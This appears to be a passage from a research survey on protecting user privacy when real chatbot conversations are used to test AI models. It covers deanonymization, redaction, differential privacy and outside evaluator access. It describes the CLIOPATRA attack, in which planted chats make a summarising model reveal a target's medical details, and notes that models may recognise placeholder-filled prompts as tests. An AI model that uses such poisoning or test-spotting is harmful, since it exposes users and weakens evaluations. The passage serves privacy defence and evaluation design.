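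Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, measured this effect among people who discuss films on Reddit. They split each person's posts into two profiles and had language models match them up among 9,781 candidates. When set so that 90% of its guesses were right, the method matched 3.1% of people whose two profiles shared one film and 48.1% of those whose profiles shared ten or more. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, found something similar with Netflix ratings. GPT-5 picked out the right person from 1,000 users 79% of the time when given two slightly altered ratings, and 99% of the time when given eight.

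These matches connect two records without naming anyone, but a model that can search the web can sometimes name the person. Ko and colleagues gave such a model 40 old AOL search histories, and it identified 10 people whom they could confirm from public evidence. Lermen and colleagues tested a model on interviews with 33 scientists, which Anthropic had published with some details removed, and judged that it named nine correctly and two wrongly. Both groups were easier to identify than most people. Ko and colleagues had picked search histories that kept mentioning the same places, jobs or interests, and the scientists had described research that they may also have published.

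The best evidence on chats themselves comes from Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026), in *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?*. They treated people's older conversations as known and tried to match later, anonymous ones to them. When they allowed a false match for 10% of the people with no older conversations on file, they correctly linked at least one conversation for up to about 10% of WildChat users and for 50% to 75% of coding-agent users. The second figure is based on only about 30 people. More old conversations didn't always help, because they also added candidates.

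If researchers publish a user's chats under a single code, anyone who identifies the user from one chat knows who wrote the rest. If each of 90 chats independently had a 1% chance of being matched to the user, an attacker would have about a 60% chance of matching at least one.

### What people disclose

*Trust No Bot* (Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2024) was an early study of this subject. It found widespread disclosures in real ChatGPT conversations and showed that standard tools for detecting personal information miss much of the context, according to *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026).

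Zaman and Garimella examined 1.24 million messages from complete ChatGPT histories that people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan had donated. A language model classified 34.5% of the messages as containing personal information. About a quarter of these concerned work or education, and about 5% concerned physical or mental health. Only 2% were mainly about personal identifiers, and slightly fewer included account details such as passwords. A filter that catches only names and numbers would therefore leave most of the personal information in place.

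### Removing names and rewriting details

Most published collections have been filtered by software that looks for names, phone numbers, email addresses and similar details, then deletes them or replaces them with placeholders. Yan and colleagues did this for ShareChat, then had a language model check the result. The method is inexpensive, but it can miss personal details. WildChat's creators also used automatic removal, and *AI Fiction in the Wild* reports that other researchers later found sensitive data the software had missed. The creators then removed that data too.

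Removing every name from a chat still leaves clues to who wrote it. *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (2025) reports that participants had agreed to the sharing of their anonymised chats, but that full anonymisation was very difficult. It gives the invented example of someone who finished a PhD in 2015, went straight into a postdoctoral job and became an assistant professor in 2018, a career history that remains visible even when the university's name is hidden.

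Zaman and Garimella tested how much a model could infer about users after they removed every message flagged as stating a fact such as the user's age, gender or religion. Their results imply that the model guessed the country correctly for about 81% of 1,057 users, compared with 43% for always guessing India. The results also imply that it guessed gender correctly about 76% of the time, compared with 66% for always guessing male. It relied heavily on stereotypes, mistook nearly half the women for men and did not place any user aged 45 or over in the right age group. Knowing someone's country and gender narrows the list of people they could be, though it falls far short of revealing their name.

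Rewriting changes the user's style as well as the details. Pham and colleagues tried one tool that made every message more formal and another that replaced identifying details with placeholders and smoothed out unusual capitalisation, emoji and catchphrases. Neither changed the number of people they could match by much, partly because they counted a person as identified if any one conversation gave them away, so a defence has to work on every conversation.

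Both methods can also spoil the test. A model may answer a polished request differently from a curt one, and curt requests are common in real use. Changing a user's age from 71 to 45 can change the correct medical advice. Placeholders avoid false details, but a model may take a message full of them as a sign that it is being tested.

Few studies have measured that last effect directly. The closest evidence comes from Williams and colleagues, who replayed conversations after software had removed personal details. GPT-5.2 mentioned being tested no more often in these replays than in live use. But the replays differed from live use in other ways that could have hidden an effect.

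OpenAI suspected a related and possibly more serious problem, that removing personal details had caused false alarms about fabricated facts. For example, if the recipient's name has been removed from a letter, a model finishing the letter might supply a name, and the grader might count it as fabricated. In live use, the model would not have needed to make one up.

Researchers could measure both effects with chats from people who agree to it. They would give a model the original version of each chat, a version with placeholders, and a version with realistic false details, then compare how often it misbehaves and how often it mentions a test. They would have to run the comparison on their own machines because it includes the original text.

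### Deleting sensitive chats

Researchers can also drop any conversation that contains something private. This protects people very well if the filter works, but it is the worst option for an alignment test because it deletes the conversations where bad advice could do the most harm, such as those about illness, money or marriage. Flattery matters little in a request to reformat a spreadsheet, which the filter would keep.

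Deletion can even reverse a comparison between models. In this invented example, a tenth of all chats are sensitive.

| Share of bad replies | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| In sensitive chats | 2% | 6% |
| In other chats | 1% | 0.8% |
| In all chats | 1.10% | 1.32% |
| After deleting sensitive chats | 1.0% | 0.8% |

Model B is worse overall and three times as bad with people in trouble, but it looks better once those people's chats are gone.

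Excluding chats with personal information could have affected the results of the web-search study by Amani and colleagues, which replayed only the remaining chats. Among the 1,000 prompts they kept, the share that led to a web search ranged from 14% for OpenAI's model to 83% for Claude. In the donated ChatGPT histories, health questions led to searches less often than travel questions did. If health questions are also more likely to contain personal details, the filter will have removed a larger share of them, and the search rates for all prompts could be different.

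A better compromise is to keep sensitive chats in the test but restrict who can read them. The tester can then report results for sensitive chats separately from the rest, as long as each group is large enough to hide the individuals in it.

### Publishing only aggregates

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) introduced Anthropic's system of the same name for studying how people use Claude without anyone reading their chats. Anthropic has since renamed the system Anthropic Insights. One model reads each conversation and answers a question about it, such as what the user wanted, leaving out identifying details. Software then groups similar answers and discards small groups. A second model writes a short description of each remaining group, and a third checks the description for private information.

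Each of these steps makes a leak less likely, but none offers a mathematical guarantee. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked their own copy of Clio. They planted chats designed to be grouped with one target's chat and to make the second model reveal what the target had written. The target chats were invented medical chats, mixed in with real chats from WildChat. Knowing only a target's age, gender and one symptom, they recovered the disease in up to 65% of cases, and when the attack produced an answer, it was almost always right. The automatic privacy check missed major leaks.

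Anthropic disputes that this would work in practice. Its *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) says that an attacker wouldn't know when a study was collecting conversations, and that planted chats would have to be picked in the random sample and pass a human review. Anthropic also hired privacy specialists at Imperial College London to attack the summaries it was about to publish. In two weeks, they identified no one, though they linked one group of chats to a popular open-source project. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit did not consider an outside researcher, or a researcher's acquaintance, who knows the study's design and plants chats to suit it.

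Sampling seems to be a strong defence for a service with heavy traffic. If a study draws one conversation in 1,000, any particular chat has a 99.9% chance of being left out. The attacker would also have to plant about 50,000 chats to get 50 into the sample. But a panel study that analyses every chat from a few hundred people doesn't have this protection.

The minimum group size hides rare behaviour from alignment tests. Suppose a study covers 250,000 conversations and drops groups smaller than 50. A fault that occurs in 10 of every 100,000 conversations would appear about 25 times, so it would be dropped. Anthropic plans to raise its minimums substantially, which will improve privacy but hide more faults.

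The models that summarise the chats can also exaggerate. Anthropic warns that if researchers ask what Claude did wrong in each conversation, the summarising model will find some fault, however trivial, in every one. Questions about misbehaviour therefore need an explicit "nothing notable" option.

### Differential privacy and the choice of unit

Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed in 2006, does offer a mathematical guarantee. It requires that a published result would have been almost as likely if any one record had been left out. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ by one record, and let M be the procedure that turns a dataset into a result, with some randomness added. M is differentially private at level ε if, for every set of possible results S,

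Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

A smaller ε gives a stronger guarantee. At ε = 0.1, e^ε is about 1.1, so including a record can make any result at most about 1.1 times as likely. If someone thought there was a 1% chance that the record was in the data, seeing the result could raise their estimate to at most about 1.1%. This limit holds whatever else they know, and even if they planted records in the data.

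The privacy guarantee depends on what counts as a record. If each conversation is a record, the levels for a person with 90 conversations add up to 90 × 0.1 = 9.

| Conversations from one person | Guarantee for that person (ε) | Bound on the probability ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 1 | 2.7 |
| 90 | 9 | about 8,100 |

At a ratio of 8,100, that 1% suspicion could rise to almost 99% without violating the guarantee. This is only an upper limit, and a real leak might be far smaller, but the guarantee no longer rules out a large one. A company could truthfully advertise a level of 0.1 while guaranteeing its heaviest users almost no privacy.

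Protecting all of a person's conversations together takes more noise than protecting each one separately. A common method adds random noise to a count, with a standard deviation of √2 × s/ε, where s is the most that one record can change the count. If each record is a conversation, s is 1, and at ε = 0.1 the standard deviation is about 14. If each record is a person with up to 90 conversations, s is 90 and the standard deviation is about 1,270. If a grader flagged 60 of 100,000 conversations for harassment, the smaller amount of noise would still allow a rough estimate, but the larger amount would make the count useless.

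The tester can avoid this by using one conversation per person, which brings s back to 1. To study whole histories, the tester can count people instead of conversations, such as the number of users whose histories led the model to flatter them. Each person then changes the count by at most 1. With 10,000 people, noise of 14 amounts to 0.14 percentage points. With the 38 students in the two-week sycophancy study, it would be 37 points, so small panels need either a weaker privacy guarantee or some other protection.

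Each further question also weakens the privacy guarantee. Publishing rates for 20 kinds of misbehaviour at ε = 0.1 each gives a combined ε of up to 2, or a ratio of about 7.4. Testers should therefore decide in advance which rates they need.

Differential privacy protects people from readers of the published results, but not from whoever runs the test, who still has the chats. Some systems, such as Urania, use it to summarise conversations. Annamalai and colleagues contrast Urania with Clio.

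### Synthetic conversations

Another approach is to have a model write new conversations that resemble the real ones, then publish or test on those. The UK AI Security Institute's simulated coding sessions, described earlier, worked this way. The invented users match no real person unless the model carries over an unusual detail from its source, such as a rare illness in a small town. Synthetic text has a formal privacy guarantee only if the process that produced it is differentially private.

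That guarantee limits how much any one person can influence the synthetic set, so the set will represent common requests well and unusual ones badly. This seriously weakens a test of rare misbehaviour, and simulating users is already difficult. Synthetic chats are more useful for developing a test than for estimating how often a model misbehaves. Annamalai and colleagues could measure how often their attack worked without exposing any real patient.

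### Sending the test to the records

A company can keep users' chats on its own servers, run an outside researcher's test there and return only the results. Anthropic tried a version of this in 2026 with Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models (Anthropic, *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude*, 2026). Each research team wrote its own questions, and Anthropic used Clio to answer them for about 250,000 conversations. The researchers received percentages and descriptions of groups of conversations, but never saw the conversations themselves. They could publish findings that Anthropic disliked.

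This keeps the sensitive chats in the study, which is a great advantage over deleting them, but nobody can read the chats behind a surprising result to see what caused it. The researchers tried out their questions on WildChat, where they could read the chats, but some questions that worked there produced misleading categories on Claude's traffic. Anthropic withheld all of Oxford's results for one question because it suspected that the wording had misled the model. It also removed or edited between 1.8% and 3.3% of the groups in each study. It cut descriptions of how people had got around Claude's safeguards, which is sensible for security but removes detail from the groups that a researcher studying how safeguards fail would most want to see.

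The pilot studied conversations that had already happened. The same arrangement would suit replay, with the outside evaluator supplying a grader and the company running it on a new model's replies. The evaluator would have to trust the company to use the right model and a fair sample. As a partial check, the evaluator could supply some invented conversations with known faults for the company to mix in with the real ones. If the grader's results for these were wrong, the evaluator would know there was a problem with the run.

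Following people for weeks is harder, because Anthropic's case for its privacy protections partly relies on each study drawing a new random sample from a different period, so that nobody can combine the results. Anthropic says it would reconsider the risks if it supported research that follows users over time. For now, outsiders can't use this route to study how a model's behaviour changes as a user's history grows.

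### When running the test discloses the chats

Replaying a private history through another company's model gives that company the text. Using a commercial model to grade the replies also shares the text with its provider, even if the tested model runs on the researchers' own computer. Removing the participant's name helps less than it might seem, because many participants will already have an account with the company, which could match the text to their old chats. Pham and colleagues carried out this kind of matching, assuming a provider that has a person's old chats and receives new ones without a name.

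Researchers can avoid the leak by using open-weight models, which they can download and run themselves. Zaman and Garimella used one to label the donated histories. This doesn't help if the model under test is available only from its developer. Encryption and secure hardware can hide a prompt from the company that processes it, but Pham and colleagues consider them too expensive for normal use or too restricted in which models and providers they support.

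### What outside evaluators can reach

OpenAI acknowledges that developers have better access to realistic conversations than outside auditors do. Several companies have recently given outsiders more access, but mostly to models rather than users' chats. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR use their most capable internal models and read the models' full reasoning. The exercise covered AI agents working inside the companies, not what happens to the public's conversations.

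Some evaluators now work inside the companies. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's (*An update on independent evaluators*). Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but can't veto the reports. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each with an agreed scope (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*). The four organizations publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

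Neither kind of access automatically includes users' chats. According to Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?*, Clio hides raw conversations even from Anthropic's employees, so an evaluator with an employee's access wouldn't see them through Clio either. At OpenAI, an evaluator's access to chats would depend on the scope of each agreement.

Embedded evaluators could still make replay more trustworthy without reading anyone's chats. They could check how the company drew its sample, which conversations it excluded and whether it ran the grader it had promised. When someone has to read chats to check a grader's judgments, the company could show the evaluators a few from users who had agreed to that.
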